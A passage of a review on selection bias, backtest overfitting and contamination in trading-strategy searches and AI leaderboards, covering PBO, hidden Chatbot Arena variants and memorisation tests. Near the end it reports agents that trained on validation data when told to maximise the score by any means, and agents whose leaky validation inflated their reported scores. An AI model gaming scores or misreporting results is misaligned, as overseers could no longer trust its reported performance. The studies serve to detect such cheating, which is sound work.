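The figures near 100% in the table are partly an artefact of rescaling each simulated series to have exactly the intended Sharpe ratio over the full period. If a strategy's total is fixed at zero, it must lose in one half whatever it gains in the other, so the in-sample winner is bound to do badly out-of-sample. On new data, the best of 100 strategies without skill would land below the median only about half the time. The second experiment used random prices without this constraint, and the result was 55%. The two halves of any finished table of returns are linked in the same way, because the totals are already fixed. Strategy A earned 11 points in total, so if the in-sample half contains 10 of them, only one is left for the other half.

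This also limits the paper's check of CSCV's accuracy. The average CSCV estimate differed from a theoretical calculation by a mean of 2.1 percentage points and a maximum of 9.9, nearly always on the cautious side. But the estimate and the calculation both used series with fixed totals. Their agreement confirms that CSCV works as intended under that constraint, but is weaker evidence about how winners perform on new data.

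A large number of splits makes the PBO look more precise than it is. Bailey and colleagues put the estimation error with 16 blocks below one percentage point, but their formula assumes independent draws. The splits are far from independent, since two halves picked at random from 16 blocks share four of their eight blocks on average. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises Bailey and colleagues for not examining this correlation. All the splits also come from one history. If every block belongs to the same long bull market, rearranging the blocks won't show how the winner does in a crash.

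A strategy can lose money even when the PBO is low, because CSCV compares ranks. If one strategy reliably loses less than its rivals, the PBO is zero. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of backtests of language-model traders, also distinguishes falling below the median from losing money. Bailey and colleagues therefore report the probability of a loss separately. In the worked example, the winner lost money out of sample in one of six splits, although the PBO was 67%.

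A high PBO also doesn't mean that the strategies are bad, because the winner may be no better than other good ones. *Mitigating Return Drag and Regime Whipsaws in Sector Rotation* (2026) calculated a PBO of 85% for nine settings of a strategy that rotates between stock market sectors. Six of the nine produced identical results, so the ranking among those six was arbitrary. The paper reasonably treats the 85% as a warning against picking a setting by its in-sample rank, not as a measure of the strategy's quality.

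The result also depends on which trials are in the table. Bailey and colleagues warn that hiding trials makes the PBO too low, and compare it to removing patients from a drug trial after the drug didn't help them. Adding strategies that always do badly also lowers the PBO. If the worked example had four more strategies that always ranked below the original four, a winner that came last of four would instead be fourth of eight, just above the median, and the PBO would drop from 67% to zero.

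It is not obvious which trials from an automated search belong in the table. Bailey and colleagues recommend including only the final result of each guided search, since the intermediate steps were never serious candidates. *What survives honest evaluation?* includes every logged trial of its language-model search, which seems right if any of them could have become the reported winner. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* applies this principle to an agent with four possible prompts and three memory settings, where each combination is run five times. A developer who selects by the average of the five runs chooses among 12 candidates, but one who reports the best single run chooses from a larger set. The review adds that a prompt revised in response to later results can't be replayed on earlier periods as if it had already existed then.

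Finally, CSCV takes the returns as given, so if the backtest assumed unrealistically low trading costs or used information from the future, the PBO will be wrong too. Bailey and colleagues call searching for strategies with a low PBO a gross misuse of the measure, because researchers who do this will overfit to the PBO.

### What happened to strategies after their backtests

The following studies compare backtests of chosen winners directly with their later results, without calculating the PBO. They can measure how far the later results fall short, but it is harder to tell how much of the shortfall is due to selection.

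*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 trading strategies that users had written and backtested on the online platform Quantopian, each with at least six months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak were more informative, and a machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtest explained 17%.

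The 2.5% is weak evidence of overfitting because six months is a very short test. A Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing them all exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month ratios. The study's better evidence of overfitting is that the more backtests users had run while developing a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest.

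Strategies that banks sell to institutions have longer live records. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the live performance of 215 of them, from 15 investment banks, with the backtests used to market them. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives the median Sharpe ratio as 1.20 in the backtests, which averaged 10.7 years, and 0.31 in the live records, which averaged 4.6 years. Only 18 strategies did at least as well live as in their backtest, and 65 had a negative live ratio. The loss was about 30 percentage points greater for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, which is consistent with overfitting because complex strategies have more settings to tune. The financial crisis explains little of the loss. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median loss was still 62% when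 the researchers compared only the last three years before launch with the first three after it.

But banks also choose when to launch. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) examined 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. Adjusted to a common volatility of 10%, they returned an average of 4.1% a year in the 12 months before launch and 1.0% in the 12 months after. When Liu compared each strategy with others that used the same source of return, such as momentum, the backtests lost most of their predictive power, because they had mainly reflected a good period for the whole category. Strategies launched after an unusually good run deteriorated most. The PBO would not detect this problem, because if a bank tests 50 momentum strategies over the same good years, those years raise the returns in all 50 columns.

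Other researchers put more blame on the search itself. InvestmentNews' *Smart-beta funds don’t live up to the backtesting* describes a study by Yang Song, Shiyang Huang and Hong Xiang of exchange-traded funds that follow such rules. The strategies beat the market by an average of 2.77% a year before listing and trailed it by 0.44% afterwards, net of fees. Song, Huang and Xiang attribute the decline to data mining in the backtests.

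Academic papers allow a cleaner separation, because a study's data usually end several years before it is published. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2017) followed 97 company characteristics that published studies had found to predict stock returns. For each characteristic, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst. The return averaged 0.58% a month in the original data. It was 26% lower than that between the end of the data and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

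Few investors could have known of a finding before it was published, so the first decline mostly reflects statistical bias. McLean and Pontiff call 26% an upper bound on this bias, because some traders read early drafts and their trades would already have reduced the profits. They attribute the further 32-point decline to investors who learned of the pattern from the published paper. Live performance can therefore fall short of a sound backtest because other people act on the same discovery. The split is disputed. Liu cites a 2022 study by Falck and colleagues that found a 43% decline after publication and attributed most of it to overfitting.

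The 26% loss is much smaller than the banks' 73%, though the first is a fall in returns and the second a fall in Sharpe ratios. One likely reason for the gap is that the academic samples were longer, averaging 27 years compared with 10.7 for the banks' backtests, and luck affects results less in longer samples.

### Retesting language-model traders

Published backtests of trading agents built on language models are far shorter. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several that cover less than a year and fewer than ten stocks, including one with three stocks over three months. The papers rarely give enough information to calculate a PBO. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* notes that the tables it reviewed contain averages, while CSCV needs every candidate's return in every period. An outsider can still run the published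 agent on more data.

Li and colleagues built a backtesting framework, FINSABER, for this purpose and used it on two agents, FinMem and FinAgent. Both agents read market data and news and decide each day whether to buy, hold or sell a stock. The team first reran FinMem on four of its original stocks over its original test period, October 2022 to April 2023. The original studies omitted details such as trading costs, so the team used a real broker's commissions. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios.

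| Stock | FinMem as first reported | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Rerun with GPT-4o | Buying and holding the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| Netflix | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Amazon | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.97 | −0.46 |
| Microsoft | 1.44 | −0.55 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Changing the underlying model turned a gain into a loss on two of the four stocks. With half a year of data, even the reported 2.68 is less than two standard errors above zero.

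The team then extended the test to 2004–2024. To avoid favouring companies now known to be successful, they drew stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window, including companies later delisted. Each selection method produced between 63 and 91 different stocks. When the stocks were chosen at random, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Buying and holding was significantly better than both agents under all three selection methods for which the paper reports tests. FinAgent earned the highest average return, 14% a year, on stocks that had recently risen, but its returns were so volatile that its Sharpe ratio was only 0.10.

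The agents took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell. In years when the index rose by at least 20%, FinAgent's ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buying and holding. In years when the index fell by at least 20%, both lost money, but FinAgent did worse.

These results undermine the published claims, but they are weak evidence about agents built on today's much stronger models. FINSABER is also a backtest, and GPT-4o may have learned in training how many of these stocks performed. Li and colleagues reply that such knowledge could only have helped the agents, which lost anyway. That defence is fair for a negative result, but if the agents had won, nobody could have told whether they were skilled or had remembered the answers.

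## Selection bias in AI leaderboards

Most of the statistics for judging the best of many backtests carry over to AI leaderboards with a few substitutions:

| In finance | On a leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Model variant, including its harness |
| Trading period | Task |
| Return in one period | Pass or fail on one task |
| Sharpe ratio | Score, or lead over a rival, relative to its standard error |
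| Backtests that the researcher never disclosed | Variants that the developer tested but never published |

The baseline is different for leaderboards, however. A Sharpe ratio of zero is a natural threshold for an investor, but an agent that passes 78% of its coding tasks clearly has some skill, so it is more useful to test whether it is better than the entry below it.

### Ten equally good variants

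In a hypothetical example, a developer tests ten variants of a coding agent on 500 tasks of a certain kind and reports the best score. Each variant would pass 78% of all such tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500), or 1.85 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best score will be too high by about 1.54 standard errors on average, or 2.9 percentage points, so the developer would typically report about 81%.

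In practice, variants of one model fail many of the same tasks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), which reduces it to about 0.9 points. Two variants then get different results on about 17 of the 500 tasks, compared with about 170 if their errors are independent.

The bias also shrinks when the variants differ in true ability. *SOTA or Luck?* calculates the bias for two models whose errors on 500 tasks are independent. If their true pass rates are 50% and 50.5%, the worse model wins 43% of the time, and the winner's score is 1.2 points too high on average. If the rates are 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always wins and the bias is about 0.01 points. A longer test also reduces the bias, but halving the bias takes four times as many tasks.

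### How much luck there is on public leaderboards

Real leaderboards mix closely matched entries with clearly worse ones, so the formula for equal variants doesn't fit them. *SOTA or Luck?* instead estimates the bias from a table with one row per task and one column per entry. Like White's Reality Check, it bootstraps by resampling whole rows, which preserves any tendency of entries to fail the same tasks.

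For SWE-bench Verified, the program draws 268 times at random from the 500 tasks, with replacement, and ranks all the entries on that sample. The winner's score on the sample is usually higher than its score on all 500 tasks, because it won partly by luck. The program repeats this 5,000 times and averages the gap between the two scores. It then multiplies the average by √(268/500), because the smaller sample is noisier than the full benchmark.

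Drawing all 500 tasks each time would be simpler, but it would underestimate the bias because it treats the observed gaps between entries as real when they are partly luck. In the paper's simulated leaderboards, where the true scores were known, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The smaller resamples removed 1.20 points of this excess, and full-size ones removed 0.95.

On 27 February 2026, SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, with two tied for the lead at 79.2%. The bootstrap lowers both scores to 78.3%. Each of the two ranked first in about 30% of the resamples, and the third entry in 26%. The paper also gives every entry a range of plausible ranks and puts neighbouring entries in the same tier if their ranges overlap, which places 13 entries in the top tier.

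The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points, so a typical new record was weak evidence that the new leader was better than the old one. Those seven records weren't necessarily false, because the previous leader's score was also inflated and much of the bias cancels out when one record is subtracted from the next.

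The size of the correction varies widely across the 14 benchmarks in the paper, from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Six of them show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction, in points | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (prompts from real users) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
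| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the two largest corrections. Tau2 Telecom also has fairly few tasks, but its correction is small because one entry is clearly ahead.

The 0.9-point correction for SWE-bench Verified may be slightly too low. It is the average of the corrections for first and second place, because the leaders are tied, and the correction for first place alone is 1.12 points. The paper also ranked the entries on a random half of the tasks and then checked the winner's score on the other half. Over 200 such splits, the winner scored an average of 1.96 points lower on the second half. Halving the number of tasks increases the bias by a factor of about √2, so this implies a bias of about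 1.4 points on the full benchmark.

The size of the top tier is less certain. The 500 tasks come from only 12 code projects, and an agent may find tasks from the same project similarly easy or hard. When the paper let each project's tasks vary as a group, the correction for first place hardly changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. The paper treats this only as a stress test because there are so few projects.

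### What the PBO would show

The probability of backtest overfitting would be easy to calculate for a leaderboard by using blocks of tasks instead of blocks of days, but nobody appears to have published such a figure. *What survives honest evaluation?* calculates the probability only for a language model's search for trading strategies. The half-split test in *SOTA or Luck?* comes closest, but it reports how many points the winner loses, not how often the winner falls below the median.

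The PBO would depend heavily on which entries were included. With all 173 entries, the winner on one half of the tasks would count as overfit only if it dropped to about 87th place on the other half. The leaders' plausible ranks run only from first to sixth, so the PBO would be close to zero. For the ten equally good variants, it would be around 50% or higher. The low figure would mean that the leaderboard reliably separates strong entries from average ones. The high figure would mean that its scores cannot be used to rank the leaders, so a buyer could reasonably choose among them by price.

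### Variants that the public never sees

These calculations cover only published entries, but developers also test variants they never publish. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength πᵢ and sets the probability that it beats model *j* at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

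For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous models. Meta was testing 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google was testing ten. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for vision models. A company could look at the scores of all its variants and publish only the one it preferred.

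Several members of the team work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they used two of its models to measure the advantage. They first submitted Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

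LMArena, the site's operator, disputes much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that sees both scores can publish the higher one. LMArena also denies favouritism, saying that any provider may test as many variants as the site has capacity for and that its testing policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some providers knew about the option.

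The two sides also disagree about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated choosing the best of many variants, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The platform's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the team chose the width of the bell curve from which the simulation draws scores, and that this width determines the size of the gain. In LMArena's own simulation, which used real votes and identical variants, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

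The formula for the expected maximum supports the smaller figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high. Any larger gain has to come from real differences between the variants. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable, but it doesn't make the comparison between companies fair, because a company with 27 attempts can pick the variant that best suits these voters and a rival with one attempt can't.

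Chatbot Arena users keep voting after a model's release, which reduces the effect of luck on its score. If a model enters the leaderboard with 3,000 votes and then collects 3,000 more, the luck in its score roughly halves. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. A fixed benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, which always has the same 500 tasks, has no new tasks to correct a lucky score.

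Private testing also gives developers more of the users' prompts. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues trained a model on three mixtures of data with different amounts from Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by people. The result is still good evidence that a model can improve on one kind of test without improving in general.

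### How much hidden testing a lead can survive

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore start from a published lead and ask how many private variants the developer could have tested before the lead would no longer be statistically significant.

Yang and Chen assume the worst case, that every hidden variant is exactly as good as the rival. They then calculate the probability that the best of *k* such variants would lead by at least the published margin. If this probability is 5% or less, the lead survives *k* variants. The probability depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated, which outsiders don't know either. They therefore report a curve showing the largest number of variants the lead survives at each assumed minimum correlation.

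One example is the top entry on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six question-and-answer benchmarks. The entry led by 2.61 standard errors. If its developer had tested only one model, a lead this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The table shows the most conservative version of the curve, which also allows for errors in the other estimated quantities.

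| Assumed minimum correlation between variants | Variants that the lead survives |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 30 |

Yang and Chen use Meta's 27 variants as a reference point, though Meta tested them on a different platform. With 27 variants, the top entry's lead would meet the threshold only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.85. Across the range of correlations Yang and Chen consider, the threshold for 27 variants is the same as for 5 to 19 independent ones.

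Pooling questions from several benchmarks can give the wrong correlation between models' leaderboard scores. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. Across all the questions, the versions' answers had a correlation of 0.90. But a leaderboard that averages the two benchmarks equally gives each GSM8K problem about ten times the weight of an MMLU question. GSM8K then accounts for 91% of the noise in the average, and the versions agreed much less on it, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the random sample.

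In 12 families of related models on the public leaderboard, the average correlation between scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71. If the ten coding variants had a correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the winner's score would be about 1.6 points too high instead of 0.9 points. Coding agents may behave differently from models that answer questions.

Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring entries from different providers. In 391 of them, the higher entry's lead was not statistically significant, even assuming no hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbours on a crowded leaderboard are the hardest entries to separate, so this is little evidence about entries fifty places apart. But for most neighbours, ordinary noise already makes the ranking uncertain, and hidden testing matters only for the few leads that are significant before any adjustment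 for it. Some of those leads are robust. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth entry's lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant under every adjustment for 27 variants when the minimum correlation was 0.56.

### Does reusing a test wear it out?

The curve is calculated for a developer who chooses the variants without seeing any results. In practice, developers look at each score before they build the next variant, which in theory can overfit a test much faster than trying variants from a fixed list. But older benchmarks have shown surprisingly little overfitting.

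*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises the two main studies of overfitting, both from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test largely carried over to the new one. Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, where entrants see a public leaderboard during the contest and the organisers decide the final ranking on separate data. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

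This is very different from the trading strategies on Quantopian, whose backtests barely predicted their later performance. One likely reason is that improvements in machine learning are often large compared with the noise, while trading signals are weak. Competing models also tend to make similar predictions, so luck matters less when comparing them. A third explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers mostly react only when a model clearly beats the previous best, so they learn little about the quirks of the test.

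Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. The number of short descriptions is limited, so a developer who ends up with one has had little opportunity to fit the quirks of the test. They had agents running on Claude Opus develop models for eight machine-learning problems, with up to several hundred attempts each. After each attempt, the agent saw its score on a validation set. A second set of data stayed hidden, and the scores on the two sets remained close throughout.

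Another agent then condensed each record-setting method into a note of at most 32 tokens, or word fragments. A fresh agent, given only this note and the training data, came within 5% of the original result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. In a separate experiment, agents that were told only whether each attempt had beaten their previous best did at least as well on the hidden data as agents that saw exact scores.

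These results are reassuring about large tests. The validation sets for the classification problems had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, while many agent benchmarks have 500 tasks or fewer. With yes-or-no feedback, an agent that makes 50 attempts and improves on its best seven times can receive about 14 million different sequences of answers. With that many possible sequences, the simplest version of the paper's guarantee keeps the final score within 4.7 points of the true value with 95% confidence if the test has 5,000 examples. With 500 tasks, the margin grows to 15 points. The actual error may be much smaller, but a margin that wide does not rule out serious overfitting.

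More detailed feedback also makes reuse riskier. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that report several criteria and let users weight them as they like. The number of test examples needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when there is a single overall score, but with the square root of the number of submissions when there are enough criteria. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, the logarithm doubles, while the square root grows tenfold.

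Allouah and Duchi showed how selection bias can distort leaderboards by attacking four language-model benchmarks. They built thousands of routers, each of which used a random rule to send every question to one of two models. They kept the rules that happened to score well and combined them by majority vote. The combined router never came first on held-out questions, but it came first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard revealed the category scores of every router that no earlier entry had matched or beaten in all categories.

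No ordinary developer works this way, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development runs into the problem. But agent benchmarks often reveal even more information. SWE-bench, for instance, publishes which tasks each entry solved. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that most of the agent benchmarks they examined had no appropriate held-out set for detecting overfitting.

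Reuse became clearly harmful when Bertran and colleagues let their agents read the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the hidden data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents working from short notes failed to reproduce the validation result at all 38 of these checkpoints but at only six of the other 64, so the method also works as a test for this kind of cheating. Correcting for the number of trials would not have caught it, because an agent that trains on the answers can get an inflated score on its first attempt.

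## Contamination: what overfitting statistics miss and what detects it

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) and the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) both measure luck, but contamination raises a score without luck. Leaked answers raise the score on every part of the data, so the contaminated entry wins on both halves when the data is split.

In the earlier example of four strategies over four years, the PBO was 67%. Suppose a fifth strategy trades on next year's prices and earns 50 points every year. It ranks first both in-sample and out-of-sample in all six splits, so the PBO drops to zero. Splitting a leaderboard's tasks into random halves would miss memorized fixes for the same reason, because a coding agent that remembers the fixes for a third of the tasks will remember them for about a third of the tasks in each half.

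### A strategy that knew tomorrow's prices

*What survives honest evaluation?* demonstrates this with real prices. Gençay's system builds trading strategies from a list of inputs, such as a stock's momentum over the past year. In one experiment, he added a forbidden input, each stock's return on the following day. He then tested a strategy that used this input, trading 453 US stocks. In the design years, 2017 to 2021, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a DSR of 1.00. Testing it on later data, from 2022 to 2025, didn't expose the leak either, because the input still contained the next day's returns. The Sharpe ratio in that period was 51.5.

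The study reports that the strategy also passed the PBO test. It gives no figure, but a strategy this far ahead wins every split, so its PBO must be close to zero. Counting more trials wouldn't help, because with five years of data, even a million worthless strategies would raise the luck threshold only to about 2.2.

Gençay deliberately chose an extreme leak, and a Sharpe ratio of 35 should make anyone suspect the data. Smaller leaks are more dangerous because their results look plausible. If a leak produced a Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years, the DSR would still be about 97% after 100 trials, assuming normal returns and trials that differ only by luck.

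To prevent the leak, the study lets its search agent combine only inputs from an approved list, which contains nothing from the future, and the software trades on each day's signal one day later. This is safer than a prompt that tells the model to ignore future information, but it can't block what the model learned in training. GPT-4.1, the main model in the study, may have learned which kinds of strategy did well between 2017 and 2021. The stock list also leaks future information slightly, because it is a recent list that includes only eight companies that left the market during the period, so most of the failed companies are missing. Gençay discloses this and argues that it makes active strategies look better, so it can't explain why those strategies failed.

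### What the search agent found

The same study let language models search for strategies without the forbidden input and counted every trial.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, design years | Sharpe ratio, later years | DSR | PBO of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky strategy | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 | Not given |
| GPT-4.1's best, US stocks | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5's best, US stocks | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
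| Agent's best, 39 exchange-traded funds | 0.37 | −0.23 | Not given | 0.80 |

GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies, 99 of them valid, and the full count was 102 trials. Its best strategy, which bet against recent price moves, had a higher Sharpe ratio than the 1.15 from simply holding the stocks. But the luck threshold for 102 trials was 1.21, so the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) fell short of the required 0.95. Over the next four years the strategy earned 4.7% in total, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%.

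The PBO did not detect this failure. It was only 1% because most of the other candidates lost money and the winner kept its rank among them. On the exchange-traded funds, the PBO was 80%, a correct warning that the winner would disappoint.

Gençay also ran five shorter searches of 18 trials each. All five ended with the same type of strategy, which trades on bursts of volatility, and all five made money in the later years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. Holding the stocks had a ratio of 0.60. The strategies' DSRs were between 0.15 and 0.29, so none passed. Some may still have been good strategies, but four years of data is too little to tell. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years to reach a t-ratio of 2.

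Among the funds, the tests did not reject an S&P 500 fund, whose confidence interval over nine years of later data ran from 0.24 to 1.53 and excluded zero. Raw profit was a poorer guide, since a strategy with random weights earned 23% over the same nine years. Gençay's own trading system for gold went through the same tests as a single trial. It had gained 34% from 2007 to 2016, then lost 13% while gold rose by 257%.

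### New versions of old tests

To detect a leak, a tester needs two scores, only one of which the leak can affect. One way to get them is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. GSM1k (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with about a thousand new problems of the same kind. A model should do equally well on both sets if it has learned the mathematics, but worse on the new problems if it has memorised GSM8K. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) cites GSM1k as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families.

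The comparison only works if the new problems are exactly as hard as the old ones. If they are slightly harder, every model appears contaminated. A new set also stops being new once it is published or a developer trains on it.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

Markets produce new test data that nobody has to write. A tester can compare an agent's results in a period that its training data covers with its results in a later period. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) did this for April to September 2021 and July to December 2024, using an open-source trading agent that chose monthly positions in five technology stocks: Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Tesla. Buying and holding the five stocks returned about 25% in both periods.

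The three standard models in the test have cutoffs between December 2023 and July 2024. The Pitinf models, which a company sells for backtesting, have a cutoff of January 2020, so both periods should be new to them. The table shows returns relative to buying and holding, in percentage points.

| Model or rule | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
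| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The standard models lost 15 to 22 points, which Benhenda attributes to memory of 2021. But random trading, which has no memory, also lost 10 points. The second period was harder for some ways of trading, even though buying and holding earned the same in both.

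The better evidence is that none of the three Pitinf models did worse in the second period. They traded in the same two periods with the same software, so a harder market should have lowered their results too. Still, the test covers only five stocks and two half-years, and Benhenda calls it a proof of concept. He also concludes that larger standard models decline more after the cutoff, but his figures don't support this. Llama 70B did better than Llama 8B in both periods and declined less between them.

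A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a control that faces the same change in difficulty but can't have memorized the tasks. For coding tasks, this could be a model with an earlier training cutoff. If two models do equally well on tasks that neither has seen, but the newer one does better on tasks that only it could have seen, a change in difficulty can't explain the gap. Even then, the newer model may be better at that kind of task.

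### Hiding names and dates

Testers can also keep the old data and mask the clues that would let a model recognise them. Benhenda cites Sarkar and Vafa, who showed that models can often identify a company from other details after its name is removed. He also cites Glasserman and Lin, who found that hiding company names could improve a model's predictions, because its general impression of a company no longer distracted it. So if a score stays the same after masking, the model may have lost the benefit of memory but gained as much from the removal of distraction.

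Data with only numbers and no text gives agents fewer clues about its source. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) gave agents data on futures contracts without contract names or dates. Each row described one contract on one day through 178 features, each showing only which tenth of the range its value fell in. The agents had to build a model that ranked the contracts by their returns over about the next 20 days.

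The team, which works for the company that runs the platform, tested four Claude models with ten prompts, five times each. It scored each run by the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, which was typically a little above 0.1. On seven of the ten prompts, the choice of model explained less than half of the variation between runs, so a single run is weak evidence of which model is better. In a second experiment, agents staked virtual money on their predictions over four rounds of about a year each. Agents using Opus 5.5 increased their balance by an average of 20.2%, compared with 11.1% for Kimi K3 and 2.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains are payouts from the platform's scoring formula, not trading profits, and no agent beat the platform's own benchmark model.

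Agents leaked validation answers into their training data even when the dates were hidden. Many tested their models on days held out from the training file, and in 28 runs the agent picked those days at random. Neighbouring days have almost the same features, and their target returns share 19 of 20 days, so training a model on Tuesday and Thursday nearly gives it the answer for Wednesday. In 26 of these 28 runs, the agent reported a score more than 0.2 above the real one, roughly tripling it. In the 115 runs that used a later period for validation, the reported scores were close to the real ones. On seven of the prompts, Sonnet 5.5 made the mistake in 18 of its 35 runs, Opus 5.5 in five and Fable 5.1 in none.

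The study also shows why comparing scores across periods can mislead. Agents could check their models on a practice year before the four graded rounds. Of the valid runs, 96% had a negative score on the practice year, but 98% had a positive score in every graded round. If a swing like this occurred around a model's knowledge cutoff, it could be mistaken for an effect of memory.

Bencsik and colleagues checked for direct cheating by leaving a decoy file of false answers where an agent searching the computer would find it. No run matched the decoy better than chance. They did not test whether a model could recognise a period from the features alone. A crash probably leaves a pattern even after dates are removed, such as extreme values in many contracts at once.

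### Asking models what they remember

A memorisation probe tests the model directly by asking for something it could hardly know without having seen it. In one study that Benhenda cites, GPT-4o gave past closing values of the S&P 500 with errors below 1% for dates within its training period and far larger errors for later dates. This is strong evidence of memorisation because nobody can work out an exact closing value by reasoning.

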